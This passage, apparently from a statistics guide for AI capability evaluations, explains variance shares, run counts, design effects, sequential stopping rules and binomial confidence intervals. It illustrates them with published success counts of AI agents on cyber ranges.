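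Variance shares on the logit scale can also differ greatly from shares of the outcomes themselves. On the logit scale, statisticians give the chance element of a single run a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. Suppose half the instances raise the log-odds by 1 and half lower them by 1, a variance of 1. The instances' share is then 1/4.29, or 23%, whatever the baseline. The share on the probability scale depends on how often the agent succeeds:

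| Baseline log-odds | Success rates on the two kinds of instance | Share on the logit scale | Share on the probability scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% and 27% | 23% | 21% |
| −4 | 4.7% and 0.7% | 23% | 1.6% |

In the second row, one kind of instance is seven times as favorable as the other, but knowing which kind a single run used barely helps predict its outcome, because nearly all runs fail. Evaluators should therefore state which scale they used. The probability scale is the relevant scale for predicting a count of successes.

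Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, fitted a statistical model of this type to 166 public results on SWE-bench Verified. Differences between models accounted for 53% of the variance in the agents' ability, differences between scaffolds for 38%, and particular pairings of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data could hardly separate model effects from scaffold effects. Among the 35 results where models and scaffolds did overlap, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. These are shares of the variance in ability on the logit scale, which leaves out task difficulty and the chance variation in a single attempt. They compare different models and scaffolds, so they don't show how much one agent's results vary. The pairing share also includes variation between repeated runs, since most pairings had only one run.

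*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reliability of a ranking depends on whether evaluators are ranking complete agents or the underlying models. Reliability here is the share of variance in the scores that reflects real differences, so a perfect result is 1. Across nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete agents, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of models. If a model does well only in one scaffold, this is a real advantage for that agent but a source of error in a ranking of models. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10, because extra tasks don't test the models in more scaffolds.

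### What the NIST and HiBayES models add

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) brings mixed-effects models into guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the publication distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to the ten instances in the example. The agent's success rate is uncertain by about 5 percentage points for those ten instances but by about 11 points for new ones, which may contain more or fewer slow services.

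They applied their statistical models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. But they answered the same table question more consistently than the same fallacy question, and their results varied more between table questions, which the averages alone would not have shown. For evaluators of ranges, the method's main benefit is that it makes them state which population a success rate refers to and lets them check some of their assumptions against the data.

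*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a related method developed by researchers at AISI, uses hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate the groups and the population they come from together. In these models, each group's estimate moves toward the overall average, and moves further when the group has little data, which is called partial pooling.

In tests of several AI models on GAIA, with up to ten attempts at each task, a model usually solved a task either every time or never. An ordinary binomial model fitted this pattern poorly. A beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success probability drawn from a beta distribution, fitted better. If that distribution has parameters *a* and *b*, the average success rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*) and the intraclass correlation on the probability scale is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1).

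For the slow-service example, *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.93 give the right average and intraclass correlation. The estimated success rate is then 6% instead of 0% for an instance with no successes in five runs, and 69% instead of 80% for one with four. A normal instance with only one success would get an estimate of 22%, far below its true 60%, because the beta distribution allows for mediocre instances, which don't exist in this range.

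A Bayesian model also needs a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. Luettgau and colleagues present their method as suitable for fewer than 20 data points, but with so little data the prior can determine much of the answer. In two of their examples, the prior for differences between subject areas puts about 95% of its weight on a standard deviation below 0.2 on the logit scale, which is about 4 percentage points near a success rate of 30%. An evaluator who copied this prior for range instances would almost rule out the slow-service problem before seeing any data. Luettgau and colleagues recommend stating priors openly and checking what data those priors imply, which would catch this mistake.

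### What ten runs can support

These models are of little use for estimating the split from only ten runs. Suppose an evaluator makes two runs on each of five instances. In the slow-service example, exactly one of the five pairs would have differing outcomes 40% of the time. This would still happen 24% of the time if all instances were equally hard, so it would be only very weak evidence that they differ in difficulty. The intraclass correlation must lie between 0 and 1, and the standard error of its estimate would be almost 0.5.

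The ten-by-five experiment gives a better but still rough estimate. Its standard error is about 0.16, so estimates from 0.1 to 0.75 would be unsurprising when the true value is 0.43. Halving the error would take 200 runs, with five on each of forty instances. Having few groups can limit precision even when each group has plenty of data. Bulut's 35 overlapping results cover 17,500 task attempts but only ten models and ten scaffolds, and the 95% interval for the models' share runs from 54% to 93%.

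With only ten agent runs, evaluators usually do better to use ten fresh instances, estimate the overall success rate, and investigate the range with script replays, which take few resources. Before the experiment, they can still use simple models of the possible causes to work out which questions the planned runs could answer.

Wang points out that a pass-or-fail test returns a single bit of information after a great deal of work. Evaluators can often also find the cause of a failure by recording the step at which each run stopped. A step that is too hard for the agent stops runs on every instance, as step 11 of "The Last Ones" did for GLM-5.2, while a faulty service stops runs at the same step only on the instances that have the fault.

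Time to success remains informative when every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on Zero Energy, so the outcome has no variance to divide, but the times varied widely. If evaluators made several runs on each instance, they could check whether the slow runs clustered on particular instances. As with aborted runs, evaluators should include unsuccessful runs, counting their time up to the moment they stopped.

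A finer score helps when it measures something close to the suspected cause, such as the time an agent needs to get past the slow service. That time may differ sharply between instances even if the final outcome rarely does. A finer score doesn't by itself make the estimated split more precise. For a normally distributed score with the same intraclass correlation of 0.43, the ten-by-five design again has a standard error of about 0.16.

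The variance in steps or time can also split differently from the variance in full-chain success. A slow server might account for most of the variation in time without changing whether the agent finishes. Ma and colleagues found a similar mismatch between partial credit and complete success. On average, GPT-5.4 came slightly closer to the correct final state than Claude Opus 4.5 (0.865 versus 0.848), but it completed fewer scenarios (41.5% versus 48.8%).

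## How many runs are needed

The number of runs evaluators need depends on what they want to claim. With ten runs, they will almost certainly see at least one success from an agent that succeeds 30% of the time. But if they compare that agent with one that succeeds 60% of the time, ten runs of each will show a statistically significant difference only about 12% of the time.

### Seeing at least one success

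If the success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *n* gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Success rate | Runs needed | Chance of at least one success in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 97% |
| 10% | 29 | 65% |
| 5% | 59 | 40% |
| 1% | 299 | 10% |

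Ten runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success only if the agent succeeds at least 26% of the time. For an agent that succeeds 1% of the time, the same chance requires 299 runs, which would cost about $25,000 at $85 per run. A 1% success rate could still matter to an attacker who can afford hundreds of attempts.

Evaluators who only want to know whether an agent can succeed may stop at the first success. With a limit of 29 runs and a true success rate of 10%, they would need 9.5 runs on average. They would use all 29 only if the first 28 failed.

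The formula doesn't hold if all the runs use one range instance. In the slow-service example, where the agent can succeed on only half of the instances, nine runs on fresh instances would be enough. On a single instance, the chance of seeing a success never rises above 50%, however many runs the evaluators make.

### Estimating a success rate

To estimate a rate within a margin *d*, evaluators can set the margin equal to 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to a 95% interval:

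*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

| True success rate | Within 20 points | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 97 | 385 |
| 30% | 21 | 81 | 323 |
| 10% | – | 35 | 139 |

The formula uses a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when evaluators expect only a few successes, so the table omits one case and the figure of 35 is rough. With ten runs and a true rate of 30%, the margin is about 28 points. If evaluators cannot estimate the rate in advance, they should assume 50%, which requires the most runs.

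The cost of a run also varies. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution of Zero Energy cost an estimated $50, compared with a median of $168. Evaluators should therefore budget using the average cost of all runs, including failures. They should also allow enough time. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, 81 runs would take about two weeks even with ten running at once.

### Telling two agents apart

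A comparison needs more runs because both success rates are uncertain. Evaluators have to choose a significance level, which is the chance they accept of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. The usual choices are 5% and 80%. For two agents with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and an average rate of *p̄*, the number of runs per agent is then

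*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For rates of 30% and 60%, this is (1.96 × 0.704 + 0.84 × 0.671)² / 0.09, or about 42 runs each.

| Success rates | Runs per agent |
|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 356 |
| 30% and 50% | 93 |
| 30% and 60% | 42 |
| 30% and 80% | 15 |

In ten runs each on "The Last Ones", the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 3 and 6 times. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives the probability that chance alone would divide nine successes in twenty runs at least this unevenly. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine runs succeed, and in 31,060 of them the first checkpoint gets three or fewer successes. Doubling this share to allow for a gap in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.37.

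A gap this large would therefore not be surprising if the two checkpoints were equally good. The first checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, so the second would have had to succeed in at least 9 of 10 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Fisher's test is also more conservative than the formula, so about 49 runs per agent would be needed for 80% power.

The best single estimate is still that the later checkpoint succeeds 30 percentage points more often. Ten runs of each checkpoint would usually miss a real difference of that size, so a p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the two are equal. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also supports an improvement, describing the later version as much stronger and the earlier one as very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber abilities. That judgment draws partly on AISI's tests, so it isn't fully independent of the counts.

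A few runs are enough when the results are extreme. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all twelve runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, described as the control model in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), failed every time. The p-value would be less than one in a million if Sol also had twelve runs, and 0.011 if it had only two. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the difference, but the test can't detect a fault that affected only one model's runs.

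### Power calculations for language models

Statisticians have used sample-size calculations for decades, but developers of language models often published scores without error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapted the standard methods to tests made up of many questions. In one example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% power required 969 questions, and Miller suggested that new tests contain at least 1,000.

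Later researchers measured quantities that Miller had treated mainly in theory. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang found that two models had to differ by about 11 points for a significant result when the analysis treated their scores separately. Comparing the models problem by problem reduced the required difference to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduced it to between 2 and 4. The software library *evalci* (2026) packages many of these methods for everyday use, and according to its documentation paper, every routine in it is decades old.

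For coding agents, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine passes through SWE-bench Verified per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Each pass covers 500 tasks, so these are 4,500 and 18,000 attempts. Their formula is

*n* = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]²

where Δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of one result. They used a typical σ of 1.5 points for a whole pass. For a single run on a range with a success rate between 30% and 60%, σ is about 47 points, and the formula gives about 40 runs to detect a 30-point difference. Someone who saw "nine runs" in the coding study and applied it to a range would get far too little data.

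### The design effect

The sample sizes so far assume independent runs. If several runs share an instance, each extra run partly repeats information about that instance. Take *k* instances with *m* runs on each, a variance of σ² for a single run, and an intraclass correlation of *r*. The number of successes on one instance has *m* variance terms of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariance terms of *r*σ², so its variance is

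*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)*r*σ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

Adding up the *k* instances and dividing by the square of the total number of runs, (*km*)², gives the variance of the estimated success rate:

(σ² / *km*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

The first factor is the variance for *km* independent runs, and the second is the design effect. With five runs on each of ten instances and a correlation of 0.43, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.43 = 2.72, so the 50 runs give as much information about the overall success rate as 18 independent runs. An evaluator who ignored the design effect would report a standard error of 6.5 percentage points instead of about 10.7.

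The same effect appears in Miller's data for MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The correct standard error was 1.88 times as large as the one calculated by treating all 2,500 versions as independent. Squaring this ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a correlation of 0.28 between versions of the same question. For estimating a model's average score, the 2,500 versions contained about as much information as 700 unrelated questions.

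Adding more runs on the same instances soon adds little information. As the number of runs per instance (*m*) grows, the equivalent number of independent runs approaches *k*/*r*, where *k* is the number of instances and *r* is the correlation between runs on the same instance. Ten instances with a correlation of 0.43 can therefore never provide more information than about 23 independent runs. In an example of Miller's with evenly spread question difficulty, collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

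The design effect also increases the number of runs needed to compare two agents. If agents with success rates of 30% and 60% each make five runs per instance, on separate sets of instances with this correlation, each agent needs about 115 runs instead of 42. Giving both agents the same instances would offset some of this increase if the same instances are difficult for both.

### Dividing a budget between instances and runs

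Fresh instances give more information, but they can also cost more. Let *a* be the cost of building an instance and *b* the cost of a run. A budget *C* pays for *k* = *C*/(*a* + *mb*) instances with *m* runs on each. Substituting this into the variance gives

(σ² / *C*) × (*a* + *mb*) × [(1 − *r*)/*m* + *r*]

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only two terms that depend on *m*. The term *a*(1 − *r*)/*m* falls as *m* rises, while *mbr* grows. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

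*m* = √[(*a*/*b*) × (1 − *r*)/*r*]

If the correlation is 0.43 and an instance costs the same as a run, the optimal number of runs per instance is 1.15, so in practice one run per instance is best. If an instance costs ten times as much as a run, the optimal number is 3.6. Three and four runs are then almost equally good, while a single run per instance would cost about 37% more for the same precision.

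Expensive models usually need only one run per instance. If an instance costs $10 to build and a run costs $85, as for Claude Opus 4.6, the formula gives 0.4, which rounds up to the minimum of one run. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $1.19 per run, it gives about three. A low correlation favors more runs per instance, because a new instance adds less information. At a correlation of 0.05, the formula gives about four runs per instance even if a run costs as much as building an instance.

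This rule gives the most efficient way to estimate the overall success rate. Evaluators who don't yet know the correlation could first run some instances twice to estimate it, or use an estimate from an earlier trial of a similar agent.

### Stopping at the first success

Evaluators who want a rate can't simply stop when they see a success and divide by the number of runs. If the first success comes in run *n*, the report would be 1/*n*. For an agent with a true rate of 10%, there is a 10% chance of a success in the first run, which leads to a report of 100%. This case alone contributes 10 percentage points to the average report. Stopping at the second run contributes another 4.5 points and stopping at the third 2.7. Over all possible stopping points, the average is

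*p* × ln(1/*p*) / (1 − *p*)

or about 26% when the truth is 10%. An agent with a true rate of 30% would receive an average report of 52%. The problem is that a lucky early success ends the experiment before any failures can balance it.

The simplest solution is to choose the number of runs in advance and complete them all. Evaluators can also continue until a chosen number of successes *s*, which must be at least two, and report

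(*s* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

If runs continue until the third success, and that success comes in run 20, the negative binomial estimate of the success rate is 2/19, or 10.5%, rather than 3/20, or 15%.

The formula works because the first run succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happens later, so scoring only that run as 1 or 0 would give an unbiased but very imprecise estimate. The formula improves on this by averaging the first run's score over all the orders in which the same results could have occurred. The stopping rule requires the last run to be a success, but the other *s* − 1 successes could fall anywhere in the first *n* − 1 runs. With *s* = 1, there are no other successes to rearrange, so the formula would give 100% if the first run succeeded and 0% if the first success came later.

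An agent that never succeeds would keep the experiment going forever, so evaluators need a limit on the number of runs. If they reach it before the *s*th success, they can report the ordinary proportion of successes. The combined rule is still unbiased, by the same averaging argument. For example, evaluators could stop at the third success or after 30 runs, whichever comes first, but they have to fix both numbers beforehand.

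### Checking after every run

Evaluators may prefer to check the results as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear. Ordinary tests and confidence intervals are unreliable when used this way, because each check adds another chance of a wrong conclusion. With normally distributed data, researchers who test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches will find a nonexistent difference 14% of the time. With ten batches, they will find one 19% of the time.

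A confidence sequence solves this problem with an interval that researchers can update after every run. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which applies the method to research on how models work internally, defines it by the requirement that all the intervals contain the true value at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A researcher can then stop at any point, for any reason. The paper's simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the checks, with less for each later one. After *n* runs, the interval extends on either side of the observed rate by

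√[ln(2/δₙ) / (2*n*)], where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²*n*²)

The formula is easy to use but gives very wide intervals for small trials. A better method for yes-or-no outcomes keeps every success rate that would produce exactly the observed count with probability greater than 0.05/(*n* + 1). If all rates from 0% to 100% were equally likely, every count from 0 to *n* would have probability 1/(*n* + 1). Dividing this by the count's probability at the true rate gives a ratio that starts at 1 and, on average, neither rises nor falls as runs are added. The method rejects the true rate only if this ratio reaches 20, and by a theorem about such ratios, the chance of that ever happening is at most one in twenty.

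| Results | Exact interval, number of runs fixed in advance | Simple confidence sequence | Better confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 0% to 96% | 4% to 73% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% | 4% to 56% | 17% to 46% |

Being able to stop at any time therefore reduces precision, but only modestly with the better method. If the first run succeeds and the evaluators stop there, that method gives an interval from 2.5% to 100%.

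A sequential test can save more runs when evaluators only have to decide between two specified rates. After each run, they compare how probable the results so far are under each rate, and they stop when the ratio of the two probabilities crosses a limit. A fixed trial would need about 16 runs to decide between success rates of 30% and 60%, with a 5% chance of wrongly choosing 60% and a 20% chance of wrongly choosing 30%. The sequential test needs an average of about 7 runs if the true rate is 30% and 10 if it is 60%. Evaluators can stop and choose 60% if the first four runs all succeed, or 30% if the first three all fail.

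*AgentAssay* (2026) uses this kind of test to check whether an AI agent that used to pass 90% of its trials has become worse. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 109 to detect a fall to 80%, whereas the sequential test needs about 52 on average if the agent hasn't changed. For an agent that has fallen to 80%, the paper gives a figure of 34, but the standard approximation gives about 54, so the sequential test probably saves about half the trials whether or not the agent has become worse.

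Savings can be larger on big benchmarks. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, cut computing costs by 80% on a leaderboard of models that process images and text by accepting an interval 2.5 points wide. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions, and its confidence sequence remains valid even if the method's predictions are poor. Neither saving applies to a single range, which has no other questions to choose from.

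Robotics is a closer parallel, because each trial takes time on a physical machine and there may be only a few dozen trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) compares two robot control programs by success or failure and lets researchers stop early or continue up to a set maximum. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) finds that sequential tests also save trials when they use finer measures of progress, which suggests that range evaluators could use milestones in the same way. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks more than two programs, and the ranking remains valid if testing stops early.

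Sequential testing saves runs but can take longer, because evaluators must wait for each result before deciding whether to start another run. When runs last a day or two, checking after batches of four or five simultaneous runs is a reasonable compromise. A confidence sequence remains valid with batches as long as evaluators count every run in a batch, including those that finish after the answer seems clear.

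### One range or several

Ten runs of 10 million tokens cost about as much as one run of 100 million, but they measure success at a much smaller budget. In AISI's comparison of seven models on two ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Even Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of only 9.8 of the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" with 10 million tokens. Ten such runs would almost certainly produce no full-chain successes, and they wouldn't show what the agent could do with more tokens.

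Given a fixed number of long runs, evaluators can concentrate them on one range or spread them out. Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time on average across network designs of a certain kind, and that its success rate varies between designs with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points:

| How evaluators use their runs | Standard error for the average across designs |
|---|---|
| 40 runs on one range | 26 points |
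| 400 runs on one range | 25 points |
| 10 runs on each of four ranges | 14 points |
| 4 runs on each of ten ranges | 10 points |

Four ranges with ten runs each therefore support a claim about networks in general far better than 400 runs on one range. Using several ranges also limits the effect of a fault shared by all the runs on one of them. These figures assume that the ranges are a random sample of the relevant networks, which real ranges are not, so the true uncertainty is larger in every row.

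The two Mythos checkpoints show that a second range can help with a comparison. The earlier checkpoint never solved "Cooling Tower", while the later one solved it in 3 of 10 runs. If the earlier one also had ten runs there, the p-value for that range alone would be 0.21. An exact test that compares the checkpoints within each range and then combines the results gives a p-value of about 0.07. This is much stronger evidence than the 0.37 from "The Last Ones" alone, but it is still above the usual 0.05 threshold.

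The main argument for using one range is that building another is expensive. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. The allocation formula also works with network designs in place of instances. If a new design cost as much as 100 runs, the best number in this example would be about 15 runs per design. If it cost as much as 1,000 runs, the best number would be almost 50. Evaluators also need many runs on one range to detect a rare success or to measure a modest change from the previous model.

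Evaluators who already have several working ranges don't have to pay for them again, so they should usually spread their runs across all of them. They should then add runs where the first results are mixed and the exact success rate matters, using a stopping rule that accounts for adding runs based on earlier results. If an agent has succeeded in all of its first dozen runs on a range, the next dozen would be more informative on a harder one.

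## Confidence intervals for rare full-chain successes

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs on Zero Energy give an estimated success rate of 100%. The true rate could be lower, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 28% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Yet the formula that most people learn for a 95% interval puts no uncertainty around this result:

*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

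Here *p̂* is the observed proportion of successes and *n* is the number of runs. When *p̂* is 1, the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Ten failures in ten runs likewise give an interval from 0% to 0%, even though they don't prove that the agent can never succeed.

### Why the usual formula fails

The formula estimates how much results vary from the observed proportion, so when a handful of attempts all give the same result, it estimates no variation. It also does badly when there are only one or two successes. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, solved "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts. For this count, the formula gives an interval from −9% to 29%.

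Statisticians judge an interval method by its coverage, the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true rate. If an agent's true success rate is 10%, it fails every run in 35% of ten-run experiments, and the Wald formula then gives an interval of 0% to 0%. The formula's 95% interval therefore contains the true rate in only about 65% of experiments.

More trials don't reliably improve the formula's coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials but only 79.2% with 592. It drops because the interval from a single success, which occurs about 15% of the time, just reaches 0.5% with 591 trials and falls just short with 592. Textbooks often allow the formula when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues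 show that this rule isn't safe, since coverage is only 91.9% for 40 trials with a true rate of 50%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness in simulated tests of language models. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples. For each of 100 randomly drawn true success rates, they simulated 200 experiments at sample sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. Even with 100 results per experiment, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

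### Clopper–Pearson, Wilson and Jeffreys intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval, used earlier for the scripted replays, allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no successes, the lower end is 0% and the upper end has a simple formula. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of *n* failures, equal to 0.025 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

which is 31% for ten runs.

The Wilson interval keeps the 1.96 standard errors but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. A rate *p* belongs to the interval if

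|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 0 of 10, squaring both sides gives *p*² ≤ 0.384 × *p*(1 − *p*), so *p* can be at most 0.384/1.384, or 28%.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and starts from a Beta(½, ½) prior, which puts extra weight on rates near 0% and 100%. After *x* successes in *n* runs, the updated distribution is Beta(*x* + ½, *n* − *x* + ½), and the interval is its middle 95%. Brown and colleagues set the lower end to 0% when there are no successes and the upper end to 100% when there are no failures.

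The methods offer different guarantees. Clopper–Pearson coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate is. Wilson coverage is approximately 95%, and Jeffreys coverage is very close to 95% on average over all possible rates, but both can fall well below it for particular rates. With ten runs, the exact coverage is:

| True success rate | Usual formula | Wilson | Jeffreys | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
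| 1.7% | 16% | 84% | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| 22% | 91% | 95% | 87% | 99% |
| 30% | 84% | 92% | 92% | 99% |

For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys intervals and call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" because its intervals are usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Wilson, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) acknowledges the extra width but points out that Clopper–Pearson's coverage never falls below the stated level.

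The Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage guarantee is useful for rare full-chain successes. An agent with the 1.7% success rate in the table has about a 16% chance of at least one success in ten runs. Even one success produces a Wilson interval that starts at 1.8%, which excludes the true rate, whereas the Clopper–Pearson interval starts at 0.3%. Wilson is a good choice for summarizing many moderate success rates, where the average width matters more than an occasional interval that misses the true rate.

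### Intervals for the published counts

| Successes | Example | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | No successes | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 22% |
| 1 of 10 | Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 0.3% to 45% | 2% to 40% | 1% to 38% |
| 3 of 10 | First Mythos Preview checkpoint, The Last Ones | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 9% to 61% |
| 6 of 10 | Later Mythos Preview checkpoint, The Last Ones | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% | 30% to 85% |
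| 11 of 11 | GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy, aborted run dropped | 72% to 100% | 74% to 100% | 80% to 100% |
| 11 of 12 | GPT-6 Astra, aborted run counted as a failure | 62% to 99.8% | 65% to 99% | 67% to 99% |
| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 74% to 100% | 76% to 100% | 81% to 100% |

The intervals assume that the runs are independent and that their number was fixed in advance. They also apply only to the conditions of the test, which for Zero Energy included the unintended extra access.

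Counting GPT-6 Astra's aborted run as a failure lowers the bottom of the Clopper–Pearson interval from 72% to 62%. One more success would have raised it to only 74%. When almost all runs succeed, one failure changes the interval far more than another success does. Either way, the data don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is more reliable than GPT-6 Astra.

Two agents' success rates can differ even when their confidence intervals overlap. UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3, which solved "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts, with closed-weight models, the best of which solved it in 6 and 7 of 10. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 7 of 10 runs from 35% to 93% and overlaps with Kimi K3's, which ends at 45%. But Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.02 for the difference between these two results. The overlap is weak evidence that the true rates are equal, because both estimates would have to be far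 off, in opposite directions, for the rates to meet there. For 1 of 10 against 6 of 10, the p-value is 0.06. The most capable closed models also completed more steps on average, 28.5 compared with 17 for Kimi K3.

### The rule of three

After a series of failures, evaluators often want only an upper bound: how high could the success rate be? A one-sided 95% bound puts the whole 5% chance of error on that side. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

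*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Failures in a row | Rule of three | Exact one-sided bound | Upper end of the two-sided interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 30.8% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 3.6% |

At ten runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound about four percentage points too high. It always errs high, so it never makes an agent look less capable than the exact bound does. Its value at ten runs is close to the upper end of the two-sided interval, but that interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side, compared with 5% for the rule. The matching shortcut for 2.5% is 3.7/*n*.

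Evaluators should choose between one-sided and two-sided intervals before they see the results. If they report a one-sided bound after ten failures but a two-sided interval after any success, the reported range would exclude a true rate of 26% about 7% of the time, instead of at most 5%.

One-sided bounds also work when every run succeeds. Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% lower confidence bound of 78% on the success rate. Which bound evaluators need depends on the claim. To rule out a high success rate, they need the upper bound, and only a long series of failures can make it low.

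### Several runs on each instance

All these intervals are too narrow if runs on the same range instance tend to succeed or fail together. One correction comes from survey statistics, where people in the same household or district tend to give similar answers. Korn and Graubard's method divides the number of runs by the design effect and uses the resulting effective sample size in the Clopper–Pearson calculation.

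In the slow-service example, the agent succeeded in 15 of 50 runs, with five runs on each of ten instances. If the runs were independent, the interval would be 18% to 45%. With an intraclass correlation of 0.43, the 50 runs are equivalent to about 18 independent runs with 5.5 successes. The Clopper–Pearson formula accepts fractional counts when written in terms of the beta distribution, and it gives 11% to 55%. Korn and Graubard's adjustment also accounts for estimating the design effect from only ten instances, which reduces the effective sample to about 14.5 runs and widens the interval to 9% to 59%.

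The beta-binomial model handles grouping more directly, because it gives each instance its own success rate. Bowyer and colleagues compared a Bayesian version with several other intervals on simulated groups of questions, varying the average success rate and the similarity within groups. Only the Bayesian interval that allowed for the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. The usual formula fell short when there was little data, even with a correction for grouping. The researchers knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data and didn't test Korn and Graubard's, so their results don't show whether it would do better on a range than the Bayesian interval.

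When no run succeeds, evaluators can't estimate the intraclass correlation at all. Fifty failures would look the same whether the instances were identical or very different. They have to take the correlation from another trial or assume one, and the assumption matters a great deal:

| Treatment of 0 successes in 50 runs on ten instances | Upper end of 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Treat all runs as independent | 7% |
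| Beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.43 | 14% |
| Effective sample size with a correlation of 0.43 | 18% |
| Count only one run per instance | 31% |

The last figure requires no assumption about the correlation because it uses only the first run on each instance, which leaves ten independent failures. This discards most of the data, but it is a safe fallback for evaluators who don't know how much their instances differ.

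### Resampling and minimum-to-maximum bands

The bootstrap is a popular way to calculate confidence intervals without assuming a distribution. A computer draws thousands of samples from the observed results, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and calculates the success rate in each. The middle 95% of these rates forms the interval.

Resampling ten failures always produces ten failures, however many times it is repeated, so the bootstrap interval for 0 of 10 is again 0% to 0%. For 1 of 10, the bootstrap gives 0% to 30%, which includes 0% even though the observed success rules it out. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were about as unreliable as the usual formula when samples were small.

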